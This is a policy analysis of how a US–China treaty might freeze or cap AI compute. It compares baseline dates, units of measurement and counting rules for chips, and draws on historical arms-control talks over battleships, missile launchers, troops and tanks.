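American proposals for managing the balance of compute use moving standards rather than a fixed year. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) proposed holding China's total compute to 10% of the American total, counting both the chips China makes and those sold to it. A later bill from the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, would set a moving standard for the quality of chips. According to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar proposes semiconductor controls for exports to China*, the government would regularly update its measures of China's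 chips and tie exports to what China can make at scale.

Choosing a ratio still amounts to choosing a date. In the example, the American lead reaches 10 to 1 around the end of 2026, so the committee's 10% is close to an end-2026 baseline. Phillips-Robins and Tan's target of 8 or 9 to 1 corresponds to a date earlier in 2026. Counting rented chips as Chinese would make both dates later, because it would reduce the American lead in every year.

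In its letter, the committee also calls for an "ever-widening gap" between the two countries. A 10% limit would widen the gap only in absolute terms. With 34 million American H100e, the gap would be at least 31 million, and with 154 million it would be at least 139 million. But the ratio would stop growing at 10 to 1 once China reached its limit, whereas without H200 imports it would double by 2028. A 10% limit therefore wouldn't suit someone who wants the ratio to keep growing.

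### Building before the date

If governments announce a baseline date in advance, every chip a country installs before that date raises the country's allowance under a freeze. A company might therefore buy chips earlier than it needs them, and its government would have little reason to object.

The United States would gain far more from such a rush. In the projection, it adds 40 million H100e in 2027, or about 3.3 million a month, while China adds about 140,000 a month. The US monthly figure is as large as China's stock at the end of 2026. A year's delay between agreeing on a freeze and counting the chips could therefore matter more than the whole dispute over smuggled and rented chips.

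China can't quickly make many more AI chips because it is short of memory, but it could import more. If Beijing admitted the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, China's stock at the end of 2026 would rise by 18%. Chinese companies have rushed to beat a deadline before, when they stockpiled high-bandwidth memory in late 2024.

Negotiators could prevent a rush to add compute by choosing a baseline date that has already passed when they announce it. Companies would then have to switch off whatever they had added since that date. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a date three months back would mean switching off about 20% of it, and one six months back about 37%. A recent date would keep the cuts small enough for companies to accept, but officials who knew about the talks could still tip them off.

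A fixed ratio based on each country's chip stocks at a future date would create the same incentive. A common ceiling set at a specific number would not, because buying more chips wouldn't raise it. Under such a ceiling, a company might even delay purchases to avoid paying for chips it would soon have to switch off.

### Sites under construction and chips on order

On any baseline date, some data centres will be half built and some chips will not yet be installed. Counting only working chips would penalise a country whose largest sites open a month later, but if the baseline included everything planned, a country could claim capacity it may never build.

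Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana shows how much could depend on this rule. Epoch AI projected that it would have 3.7 million H100e by January 2028, more than China's projected stock at the end of 2026. If the baseline were set at the end of 2027, a delay of a few weeks could remove the whole site from the American total. Ulanqab, the largest known Chinese site, is due to grow from 123,000 to 388,000 H100e by September 2027. Counting the planned buildings a year early would add 265,000 H100e, about 8% of China's projected stock at the end of 2026.

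The United States would probably gain from a rule that counted only documented plans. The Federal Reserve staff had too little information about Chinese projects to include them in their chart of planned clusters. Even outside China, some planned clusters had no completion year, and the staff included those below the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s in the total for 2030. If each government could instead declare its own plans, both would have a reason to exaggerate.

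A baseline that included chips on order could favour China. Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s by April 2026. Counting these would have more than doubled China's end-2025 stock, although most of them never reached the mainland.

Counting delivered chips is a reasonable compromise, because shipping records and inspections can confirm deliveries. A treaty would still need a rule for the H200s in Hong Kong, which is part of China but has its own customs border. The treaty could also let a country finish a site under construction if that country retired an equal amount of older compute.

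### Retired and replaced chips

Old chips make little difference to today's totals. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips from its estimates because the stock is growing so fast that recent sales dominate it. Based on Epoch's growth rates, about 90% of the compute sold by the end of 2025 was sold in 2024 and 2025.

That would change under a freeze. If nobody could add to the total, the average chip would get older every year, and most new chips would replace old ones. If chips last five years, American companies would need to replace 2.8 million H100e a year to hold 14 million, a small part of what they now buy. China would need 360,000 a year to hold 1.8 million, which Huawei could supply even without foreign memory if Chinese memory production grows as Epoch AI expects. To hold 5 million, China would need 1 million a year, about as much as all Chinese designers are making in 2026 with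 the help of stockpiled foreign parts.

The treaty would have to specify what counts as an equal replacement. If owners could replace chips one for one, swapping an H100 for a B300 would multiply capacity by 2.5. American companies would gain most from that rule, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster than Huawei's. If the treaty set the limit in H100e instead, replacement wouldn't raise a country's rated capacity, though newer chips would use less electricity and might have better memory.

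A freeze would also reward companies for keeping old chips. A company planning to scrap 10,000 H100s in December would do better to wait until after a 31 December count, then replace them. Old chips can stay useful for years. Phillips-Robins and Tan think DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the United States tightened its controls in 2023.

Inspectors couldn't count the chips for an early-2022 baseline, because owners have since scrapped, resold or moved many of them. They would have to rely on sales records, which rarely show who ended up with a chip.

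### China's case for an early date

A Chinese negotiator's best argument would be that the American lead is partly due to American policy. Before 2022, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan, the United States generally tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. In 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it would instead "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in some of them, including advanced chips. A baseline after October 2022 would measure China's stock after the United States had deliberately limited it.

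American politicians have supplied evidence for this argument. In a December 2025 letter, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) credits controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory with preventing Chinese firms from making key components at scale. In the headline of its press release about the letter, *Moolenaar* (2025), the committee says that Chinese chip production lags far behind "Thanks To American Export Controls".

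The end of 2025 would be an especially bad baseline for China. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia's official exports to China paused that year after the US tightened controls on the H20. A count on 31 December would fall after these exports paused and before any H200s arrived.

China could also object that a treaty is harder to undo than an export control. A later president can relax the controls, as Trump did for the H200. If China signed a freeze based on its 2025 stock, it would be accepting the effect of the controls for as long as the treaty lasted, even if the United States repealed them. Using the early-2022 ratio or a common ceiling would meet this objection.

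### The American reply

An American negotiator could answer that the controls respond to a security threat, so the United States owes China no compensation for them. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) supports that view by arguing that democracies must stay ahead because authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to repress their citizens and change the balance of power. That argument would probably be popular in Congress, but Beijing would hardly accept it.

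A reply based on spending might be more persuasive. McGuire estimates that American cloud companies outspend Chinese ones seven to one on AI data centres. In the projection for 2026, American companies add about 13 times as much compute as Chinese ones. If a dollar bought as much compute in China as in the United States, that ratio would be closer to seven to one. On this rough comparison, spending explains a large part of the American lead, and the controls and the weakness of Chinese chips explain the rest. But Chinese companies might have spent more if they could have bought better chips, so the comparison probably understates the effect of the controls.

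Beijing has also kept its own stock down by refusing large imports of H200s in 2026 after Washington had approved them. By the end of that year, the Chinese stock therefore no longer reflects American policy alone. This is a good argument for preferring the end of 2026 to the end of 2025 as the baseline, but it doesn't justify ignoring the three years of controls before that.

The United States could offer to lift some chip controls once a cap was in force. If the cap already limited China's total compute, Washington would have less reason to limit the quality of each chip, and Chinese companies could replace their Ascend chips with Nvidia ones. China would get better hardware and easier maintenance, but its compute allowance would stay the same. The offer might not satisfy Beijing, whose treatment of the H200 suggests that it may not place much value on access to foreign chips.

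### Would either country gain by waiting?

Americans disagree about how secure their lead is. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Trump's Misguided Chips Deal With China* (2025) calls the lead tenuous because most of the computing capacity for the 2030s doesn't exist yet. The Carnegie Endowment points to the limits of the American electricity grid, slow permits and political opposition. If they are right, the United States should want a baseline soon. The projections to 2028 suggest it should wait, unless it plans to sell China millions of H200s.

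Whichever country is ahead, both governments have a reason to prefer an early freeze on hardware. Gan examines Plan A, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the two countries make a deal in 2029 and pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. If compute keeps growing during a pause, a country that cheats can catch up faster. A hardware freeze would stop this source of instability. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to less than 6 after two years, and after about 19 months the burden of deterring a secret advance outweighs the benefit of the agreement. The example assumes that compute doubles every six months, faster than the nine months Epoch AI finds for new chips worldwide.

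However, China may not think it needs a deal. *AI 2040*, a critique of Plan A, doubts that Chinese leaders will expect to fall far behind, given China's lead in electricity, robots and many other industries. One of Plan A's authors replied that the country falling behind will generally have more reason to want an agreement. If both governments expect to be stronger in a few years, they will prefer to wait while the American stock grows by tens of millions of H100e a year.

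## Which unit of measurement would favour which country?

In 2026 Huawei will make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia, but its chips will have less than 4% as much combined computing power. Negotiators who had agreed on a baseline date would still have to choose a unit of measurement, such as the number of chips or their total computing power.

If a freeze starts on the baseline date, both countries keep all their hardware whatever the unit, so the choice matters only when they begin replacing it. Under an equal ceiling, the choice matters immediately. If each country could use 1,000 MW for AI, the United States would have about 1.2 million H100e at Colossus 2's efficiency, while China would have about 480,000 at Horinger's. A ceiling of 1.2 million H100e each would let China have two and a half times as much compute as the power limit would. Equal limits therefore favour China more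 when the unit gives its chips less weight, as H100e does compared with megawatts.

Negotiators could also take a ratio measured in one unit and apply it to a cap set in another. For example, if they saw that Huawei makes 25% as many chips as Nvidia and let it make 25% as much compute, Huawei's output in H100e could grow more than sixfold.

### Published figures in each unit

| Comparison | Unit | Chinese side | American side | Chinese side as % of American |
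|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company: Huawei and Nvidia, 2026 output | Chips | 1.5 million | 5.9 million | 25% |
| Company: same | Memory capacity | 182 million GB | 1.7 billion GB | 11% |
| Company: same | Memory bandwidth | 3.9 million TB/s | 68 million TB/s | 5.7% |
| Company: same | Operations | 880,000 H100e | 23 million H100e | 3.8% |
| Company: same, only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM | Memory bandwidth | 1 million TB/s | 68 million TB/s | 1.4% |
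| Company: same, only Huawei chips with Chinese HBM | Operations | 120,000 H100e | 23 million H100e | 0.5% |
| Site: Horinger and Colossus 2, autumn 2026 | Power | 170 MW | about 940 MW | 18% |
| Site: same | Operations | 81,000 H100e | 1.11 million H100e | 7% |
| Country: China (with smuggled chips) and five US hyperscalers, end of 2025 | Operations | 1.8 million H100e | 14.2 million H100e | 13% |
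| Country: China and the US, Europe 2031's forecast for 2031 | Power | 15% of world | 69% of world | 22% |
| Country: same, converted earlier | Operations | not given | not given | 9% |

Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can move data between its memory and processor. Epoch AI publishes bandwidth shares only for chips with Chinese-made HBM. The rows for Huawei's whole output are totals for its expected 2026 chips: 750,000 of the 950PR (128 GB, 1.6 TB/s), 430,000 of the 910C (128 GB, 3.2 TB/s) and 320,000 of the 950DT (96 GB, 4 TB/s).

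1,180,000 × 128 GB + 320,000 × 96 GB ≈ 182 million GB

750,000 × 1.6 + 430,000 × 3.2 + 320,000 × 4 ≈ 3.9 million TB/s

Horinger's size relative to Colossus 2 depends on which Colossus 2 figures are used, because that site is growing so quickly. Epoch AI's figure of 7% by compute compares Horinger with a Colossus 2 of 1,112,000 H100e. At Colossus 2's current 1,180 H100e per megawatt, that much compute would need about 940 MW, and Horinger's 170 MW is 18% of that. With the latest figures for Colossus 2, Horinger is 14% of its size by power and 5.5% by compute. Either pair is sound, but 18% by power should not appear beside 5.5% by compute, because the two percentages assume different sizes for Colossus 2.

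Older figures could mislead much more. SemiAnalysis estimates that Colossus 2's power capacity was 0.4 GW in January 2026 and could reach 2.4 GW by the end of the year, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Colossus Илона Маска растёт на глазах* (2026). Dividing Horinger's August figure of 170 MW by Colossus 2's January figure gives 43%. But Epoch AI puts Horinger at only 42 MW in January, about 10% of Colossus 2's capacity, and expects it to reach 216 MW by late December, or 9% of SemiAnalysis's year-end figure. Even these percentages are rough, because SemiAnalysis tracks equipment that supplies the whole site and Epoch's figure covers only the computing hardware.

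### Chips and megawatts

A cap on the number of chips would reward whoever gets more computing power out of each one. Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei in 2026, and by 2027 its best chip should be about 17.5 times as fast. If owners could replace this year's chips one for one with each company's best 2027 model, the ratio would become:

3.9 × 17.5 ≈ 69 to 1

A freeze measured in chips would not set China back on the first day, and its 25% would look generous. But China would fall much further behind with each round of replacements, even though neither side had added a chip.

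The treaty would also have to define a chip, which can mean a single die or a finished package that contains several. The largest die is about 850 mm², the maximum printable area. According to Epoch AI, TSMC plans packages 5.5 times that area in 2026, 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028. If the treaty counted packages, Nvidia could put more dies in each one without raising its count. Huawei would do the same, since it plans to get most of a fourfold improvement by 2028 from larger dies or more of them per package. Counting dies would stop both companies from gaining this way, but Nvidia would still fit about twice as many transistors in the same area than Huawei.

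Measuring in megawatts gives a similar result. SemiAnalysis calculated that Nvidia's GB200 rack does 2.3 times as much work per watt as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*. Xataka quotes a SemiAnalysis figure of about 2.5 for Nvidia's latest chips. The site estimates for Colossus 2 and Horinger also differ by a factor of 2.5.

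That factor would probably grow. Nvidia claims a 5.4-fold gain per megawatt for its Rubin chips, whereas Horinger may get less efficient by this measure. A building expected to open there in February 2028 would add 37,000 H100e for 135 MW:

37,000 ÷ 135 ≈ 274 H100e per MW

The site now gets about 480. The new building will use the Ascend 950DT, which has a lower H100e rating than the 910C but 25% more memory bandwidth per chip. The 910C's 8-bit rating is an assumption. An operator limited by power might still want the 950DT for running finished models, but the site would appear to get worse if its compute were counted in operations.

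A megawatt cap would also take away one of China's advantages. China can supply electricity for data centres more easily than it can supply chips, while the reverse is true for American developers. The cap would limit electricity, which China has plenty of, and leave American companies free to improve their chips.

American companies would also prefer megawatts to operations if the baseline date were in the past. Power at the largest sites doubles about every ten months and compute about every seven. A year-old baseline would therefore permit the largest site 43% of today's power but only 30% of today's compute.

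### Operations and memory

Under a cap measured in operations, faster chips would not raise a country's total, because each chip would use up the allowance in proportion to its speed. A freeze would not take compute from either country at first, and the ratio between their total rated speeds would not change. Chip owners would then look for improvements that the unit doesn't measure, mainly in memory.

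Nvidia's H200, for example, contains the same processor die as the H100, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The H100 has five stacks of HBM, while the H200 has six stacks of a more advanced type and therefore runs trained models faster. Each chip counts as 1 H100e, so a country under an operations cap could replace all its H100s with H200s without using more of its allowance.

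The United States would probably gain more from this than China, because Nvidia takes about half of the world's HBM and Huawei is short of it. But China already has many chips with strong memory for their rated speed, which would make its stock look larger in bandwidth. An H20 has about 4 TB/s, compared with 3.35 TB/s for an H100. China's 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100s by operations, would count as far more by bandwidth:

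1,500,000 × 4 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 1.8 million H100s

Counting by bandwidth instead of operations would raise China's end-2025 stock from 1.8 million to about 3.4 million H100 equivalents. Nvidia's B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s by operations and 2.4 by bandwidth, so the American total might not change much. If it didn't, the hyperscalers' lead would fall from 8:1 to about 4:1. This estimate is rough because nobody has converted Google's and Amazon's chips in the same way.

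China's position would also improve faster in bandwidth than in operations. Counting only chips with Chinese-made HBM, Epoch AI projects that Huawei's output by bandwidth will rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. By operations, it would reach only about 1%. Memory bandwidth has historically improved more slowly than processing speed, so being three or four years behind leaves Huawei with a smaller gap in bandwidth.

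A cap on memory bandwidth would still let American companies add processing power. Nvidia's B300 performs more than three times as many 4-bit operations as Huawei's 950DT for each terabyte per second of bandwidth. Huawei could also offer more processing power under the cap with its 950PR, which has the same processor as the 950DT but only 40% of the bandwidth, so an owner could hold two and a half 950PRs for every 950DT. The 950PR would suit prefill, the stage in which a model reads its input, and Huawei can make it without scarce HBM.

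The bit length matters as well. Epoch calculates Huawei's 3.8% share from TPP, the export-control measure, and converts it into H100s. For the B300 that gives a higher number than the 8-bit rating does:

TPP: 13,500 × 4 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 3.4 H100s

8-bit rating: about 2.5 H100e

The B300 is especially fast on 4-bit numbers, which raises its TPP. If all of Nvidia's 2026 chips were B300s, their 8-bit total would be about 15 million H100e and Huawei's share would be 6%. Some will be Rubins, which are faster, so Huawei's share in 8-bit operations lies between 3.8% and 6%.

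### Chips designed to a threshold

Nvidia changed its products for China each time the US changed the unit used in its export controls. The first controls, in October 2022, applied to chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and links to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept the full 8-bit and 16-bit speed of the A100 and H100 but had links of only 400 gigabytes per second. An H800 therefore still counts as 1 H100e. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s and wrote its software to use the slower links efficiently.

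In October 2023 the United States dropped link speed from the test and relied on TPP and performance density, which is roughly TPP divided by die area. A chip needed a licence if its TPP was at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20 with a TPP of 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 limit, and a density of about 2.9, about 9% below the 3.2 limit. Since the limits didn't cover memory, Nvidia could give the H20 more memory bandwidth than an H100.

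The US did not require licences for the H20 until April 2025, when it also began requiring them for any chip that matched the H20's memory or link bandwidth. The January 2026 rule for the H200 combines two units, allowing case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6.5 TB/s. This time officials seem to have fitted the limits to existing products, since AMD's MI325X, with a TPP of about 20,900, just qualifies.

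A treaty cap would be less abrupt than these thresholds. Going 1% over an export threshold can shut Nvidia out of a whole market, while a chip that is 1% faster would use only 1% more of a national allowance. But chip designers would have the same reason to improve whatever the treaty didn't count, and their customers would be entire countries. Limiting both operations and memory bandwidth would give designers less room to work around the cap. Negotiators would also have to agree on a second baseline, and China's position in bandwidth is quite different from its position in operations.

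### The Inference Performance Index

In November 2026, Epoch AI published the Inference Performance Index (IPI), an alternative to counting operations. It estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. According to the iXBT article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index assumes that each request has a context of 262,000 tokens already processed and stored, and that the model handles about 1,000 more.

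With so much stored context, performance depends on memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. The system keeps every request's context in memory, so memory capacity limits how many requests it can handle at once. It rereads that context to produce each new token, which takes memory bandwidth. Large models are also spread over several chips, which have to exchange results. Numbers stored in fewer bits take up less space and are quicker to move and multiply, which favours chips that support them.

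Chips that are strong in all these respects rate much higher on the index than in H100e. Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of an H200 by the index, but only about two and a half times by 8-bit operations. In mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, accounted for 50% of the total processing speed of all AI chips ever sold, but 73% of their capacity for agents. Google's seventh-generation TPU accounted for another 14% of that capacity.

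That leaves 13% for all other chips, including the H20s, H800s and Ascends that make up most of China's stock. American companies own most of the H100s, H200s and older TPUs in that group. Excluding smuggled Blackwells, China's share by the index must therefore be well below 13%. It could be lower than its 9% share by operations, but the H20's strong memory raises it, so the net effect is uncertain.

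A freeze based on the index would also go out of date faster. Capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to the second quarter of 2026 (90% interval 4.2 to 5.1), while capacity in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. A year-old baseline would therefore have permitted 22% of the current total measured by the index and 38% measured by 8-bit operations. Epoch expects the difference to shrink. Newly sold chips added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier, and the gain from the GB300 to Nvidia's next platform is a factor of about 2.2, not 8.

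The index is useful for judging how much work a country's chips could do, but it would make a poor legal unit. It doesn't account for the maturity of a chip's software. When Epoch tested it on Kimi K3, a Chinese model, a GB300 achieved only about half the calculated throughput. Scores also depend on the chosen workload. A shorter context, for example, would make memory less important and raise the relative score of chips with less of it. Each government would therefore argue for the workload that let it get the most computing power from its allowance. And since the index measures inference, a cap based on it wouldn't directly limit training.

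### The largest site and yearly production

A treaty that limited only the size of each country's largest site would leave total compute uncapped. Under a freeze, the largest US site would remain 12 times the size of the largest known Chinese site. An equal ceiling would help China at first. If no site could exceed 150,000 H100e, Colossus 2 would have to give up 90% of its compute, while Ulanqab could still grow by a fifth.

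American companies could then recover much of what they had lost. They have far more chips, and Google already trains models across several data centres, so they could build ten sites of 150,000 H100e in place of one larger site. A lot of money would depend on how a site was defined. Epoch usually groups buildings less than 10 km apart, so under its definition a developer could start a new site by building 11 km away.

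Freezing yearly production would favour the United States both immediately and over time, because China's share of new compute is smaller than its share of the existing stock. If each country were held to its 2026 output, the ratio of their stocks would gradually approach the ratio of their production as old chips wore out. The production ratio is 26 to 1, counting only Nvidia and Huawei.

But Chinese companies can also use imported chips, such as the H200s in McGuire's scenario, which a limit on Chinese production would not cover. The Institute for Progress expects chips designed in the United States to provide about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027, according to a study described in ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, which cites the *South China Morning Post*. A limit on Chinese designers would cover only the remaining 35% or so.

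It is also unclear which country's production an Nvidia chip should count towards. TSMC makes most of the processors in Taiwan, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. Little of Nvidia's output is made in the United States, so a treaty that capped production would have to count chips by the designer's country or include Taiwan and South Korea.

### How the AI Diffusion rule counted

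The United States has already written national compute caps into law, though not for itself or China. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion rule in January 2025 and announced in May that it would rescind it, two days before companies had to comply. Close allies could import advanced chips without a national limit, and China remained subject to the existing ban. Most other countries could each import 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027:

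790,000,000 ÷ 15,840 ≈ 49,900 H100s

The cap applied to three years of imports and ignored chips already in the country, so the bureau didn't need a baseline count. Every covered chip used up the allowance in proportion to its TPP. A country could have imported about 14,600 B300s, or about 20,000 if the bureau had counted 8-bit operations. Chips below the export threshold, such as the H20, didn't count toward the cap, so a country could have bought any number of them.

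Several exceptions made the cap much looser in practice. A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without counting against the national cap. A government that signed an agreement with Washington could have its cap doubled. The largest exception covered approved companies with headquarters in the United States or a close ally. Their chips didn't count against the host country's cap, but they had to keep at least 75% of their AI compute in the United States and allied countries and no more than 7% in any one other country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs at home.

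The rule counted most chips by location but exempted some by owner. A data centre in India would have counted against India's allowance if an Indian company owned it, but not if Microsoft did. This suited the US government, which wanted American companies to run the world's data centres. China would be very unlikely to accept the same exemption in a treaty with the United States, because American companies could then expand abroad without being subject to any cap.

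### Owner, location and user

At the end of 2025 China had about 1.8 million H100e by owner or by location, if smuggled chips are included, and 2.8 million by user. A freeze on that date would set China's baseline a million H100e higher under the user rule. But Chinese companies could end up with more compute under the owner or location rule, because they could go on renting abroad without limit. Beijing might therefore prefer one of those rules despite the lower baseline.

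The Institute for Progress study gives figures to test this with. It puts the compute available to China at 4.6 million H100e in 2026, of which 1 million comes from foreign cloud services. By the end of 2027 it expects the rented part to reach 2.8 million. If a freeze took effect at the 2026 level, Chinese companies could then use:

Location rule: 3.6 million in China + 2.8 million rented = 6.4 million

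User rule: 4.6 million in all

The location rule would leave them with nearly 40% more, but only if the US lets China keep renting foreign compute. The same study recommends tighter limits on Chinese access to foreign clouds, and the remote-access rule of November 2026 imposes some. If the rented supply fell to zero, the location rule would leave China with 3.6 million H100e, while the user rule would let it replace the lost million with its own chips, if it could make or buy them. So China should prefer the location rule only if it expects to keep renting. Otherwise, it would want the treaty either to count by user or to guarantee access to foreign clouds.

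For the United States, the choice between counting compute by owner and by location matters more. A location rule would cap compute on American soil but leave American companies free to build in Canada, the Gulf or Malaysia, unless those countries also accepted caps. Building abroad would let them avoid the shortage of grid connections at home as well as the treaty's limits. Chinese companies could build abroad too, but they have less money and can't freely buy Nvidia's chips.

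An owner rule would count those foreign data centres as American, which is probably why Beijing would want it. But the rule would fail if ownership were easy to rearrange. For example, an American developer could have a Japanese or Emirati company buy chips and rent them to it, and those chips would count towards neither side.

Under a user rule, the same chips would count as American. But the United States would start from a smaller baseline, because it would exclude the chips that European and Indian customers rent from American cloud companies. After the freeze, those companies could build as much as they liked for foreign customers. If a foreign customer later left, the chips it had rented would count as American as soon as a developer in California rented them, and the United States might exceed its cap even though no one had bought or moved a chip.

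## How can a baseline be fixed when the two sides dispute the figures?

Washington and Beijing could agree on a date, a unit and a counting rule and still disagree about how many chips China has. Governments have had similar disputes over battleships, missile launchers and soldiers. They settled the battleship dispute by trading ships. They avoided part of the missile launcher dispute by banning new construction instead of stating a total. They never agreed on the number of soldiers, despite 15 years of talks.

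### Battleships, 1921–22

At the Washington Naval Conference, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the United States, Britain and Japan stop building capital ships and keep them in the ratio 10:10:6. Japan wanted a larger share. In a telegram published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, the US government claimed that it had based Japan's ratio on existing naval strength, including work already done on unfinished ships, rather than choosing it.

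Counting unfinished ships helped the United States, which had 16 capital ships in its building programme. The Japanese delegation put the existing strengths of Britain, the United States and Japan at 147 to 100 to 70.5, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. By that count, Japan would have been allowed 70.5% of the American tonnage instead of 60%, and Britain 47% more than the United States instead of parity.

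The argument centred on one Japanese battleship, the *Mutsu*. Hughes's plan treated it as launched but unfinished, so Japan would have had to scrap it. Japanese newspapers insisted that it was already in commission, according to *The Naval Ratio*, a November 1921 press report in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past. Another report in the archive put the ship at 98% complete.

The three powers settled the matter with a trade. Japan kept the *Mutsu* and scrapped an older ship. Hughes said in an official statement (Papers Past, *Smaller Navies*) that this changed the tonnage only slightly but affected efficiency considerably, because the *Mutsu* was a very modern design. To restore the balance, the United States finished two ships that were about 90% complete and scrapped two older ones. Britain could build two new ships if it scrapped four old ones afterwards. The treaty, published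 by Britain's foreign ministry (FCDO, 1924), specified the ships each country could keep and required the three powers to dispose of all others, "built or building".

Japan did not get the higher ratio it wanted. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Japan's chief delegate, Katō Tomosaburō, accepted 60% but asked for something in return. The final agreement also limited defences in the Pacific.

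A similar trade could settle disputes about half-built data centres. The powers all knew that the *Mutsu* existed and which navy owned it, and they disagreed only about how to classify it. With smuggled chips, however, one government would have to prove that the other has them at all.

### Missile launchers, 1972

The SALT I Interim Agreement froze American and Soviet launchers for strategic missiles. Its first article commits both countries not to start building more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after 1 July 1972, but it sets no total (*SALT I*, 1972). Satellites could photograph a new silo under construction, so each side could check this promise without agreeing on how many silos the other already had.

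The agreement froze the number of submarines in service and under construction on the day it was signed, and a protocol, available from NTI, gave figures. Either country could exceed its baseline, up to a limit, by retiring an equal number of older launchers.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline for submarine launchers | 656 | 740 |
| Limit after replacing older launchers | 710 | 950 |
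| Limit on modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| All strategic missile launchers | 1,710 | 2,348 |

The Soviet Union ended up with 37% more launchers. The reference article *SALT Treaties* notes that the count left out strategic bombers and nuclear weapons based near the other side's territory, which offset the Soviet advantage. The agreement also did not limit the number of warheads per missile, so both countries could add warheads without adding launchers. The Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes the agreement as a holding action that gave the two governments time to negotiate a fuller one.

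The equivalent for AI would be to ban new chips after a certain date instead of capping a total. Inspectors could enforce the ban at the few factories that make advanced chips, and satellite images could reveal new data centres. But the images wouldn't show servers installed inside an existing building. A ban also wouldn't establish how many worn-out chips a country may replace, so a long-lasting freeze would still need a count of each country's chips.

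### Soldiers, 1973–89

The talks on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) were about troops in Central Europe. NATO wanted both alliances to come down to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops each. Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, describes how the two sides' figures for the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact differed. The Pact declared 805,000 ground troops as of January 1976, while the West put the number more than 150,000 higher. The cuts needed to reach the ceiling were therefore very different:

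Eastern figure: 805,000 − 700,000 = 105,000

Western figure: about 960,000 − 700,000 = 260,000

Different counting rules may explain much of this gap. The West counted everyone in an army uniform, while the East counted people who did jobs that normally belong to ground forces. NATO asked for figures on individual divisions to find where the counts differed, but the East accused it of using the dispute to gather intelligence. When both sides updated their numbers in 1980, the gap was still about 150,000.

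NATO also had trouble counting its own forces. France refused to let anyone count its troops in West Germany as NATO forces. *Conventional forces and arms limitation in Europe* (Lellouche and Paolini, 1989) reproduces 1975 figures in which including the 58,000 French soldiers cuts the Warsaw Pact's lead from 183,000 to 125,000. The Western allies also disagreed about the Pact's strength. Under a draft instruction in the CIA's archive, American delegates were to register a formal reservation if a conference voted for totals materially higher than those agreed in June.

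In December 1985 NATO dropped its demand that the two sides agree on troop numbers before the first cuts (Reagan Library, 1986). It proposed that 5,000 American and 11,500 Soviet soldiers leave first, and that the two sides then exchange detailed figures and each carry out up to 30 inspections a year. The East rejected the inspections. Even with NATO's demand dropped, the talks ended in 1989 without a treaty, after more than 450 sessions.

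By then Soviet leaders had changed their minds about publishing figures. In July 1988 the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that the West already knew their strength to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. RRCHNM's *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting* records him arguing that Western intelligence would notice if the published figures were too low, and that inspectors would find out if they were too high.

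The Pact published its data six months later. It reported having 59,470 tanks, more than NATO's estimate of 51,500, partly because it included light tanks that NATO left out. Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* traces many of the other differences to similar choices, such as whether to count sailors or smaller guns. An American official thought the Pact's figures were "in the right ballpark" (Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks*).

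Yazov's argument for honesty doesn't yet apply to smuggled chips. American estimators can only narrow China's smuggled stock to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e, so China could declare almost any number in that range and no one could prove it wrong.

### Tanks east of the Urals

The MBFR talks gave way to negotiations on the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 countries signed in November 1990. The treaty covered military equipment between the Atlantic and the Urals. The day before the signing, the countries exchanged lists of what they had. According to a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, American officials thought the Soviet list was short by 20,000 to 40,000 items, including at least 6,000 tanks.

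Soviet diplomats explained that their army had moved thousands of weapons out of the treaty area during the negotiations. It had sent 8,000 tanks to units in Asia or to depots beyond the Urals, and had destroyed, exported or converted more than 4,000. The number of Soviet units open to inspection had fallen from about 1,500 to fewer than 1,000.

The countries had 90 days to correct their lists. By January 1991, American intelligence had lowered its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items, or 3% to 4% of what the Soviet Union had declared, and this part of the dispute faded. But the Soviet Union had reassigned three army divisions to the navy and claimed that their weapons no longer counted. President Bush refused to submit the treaty to the Senate until the two governments resolved this issue.

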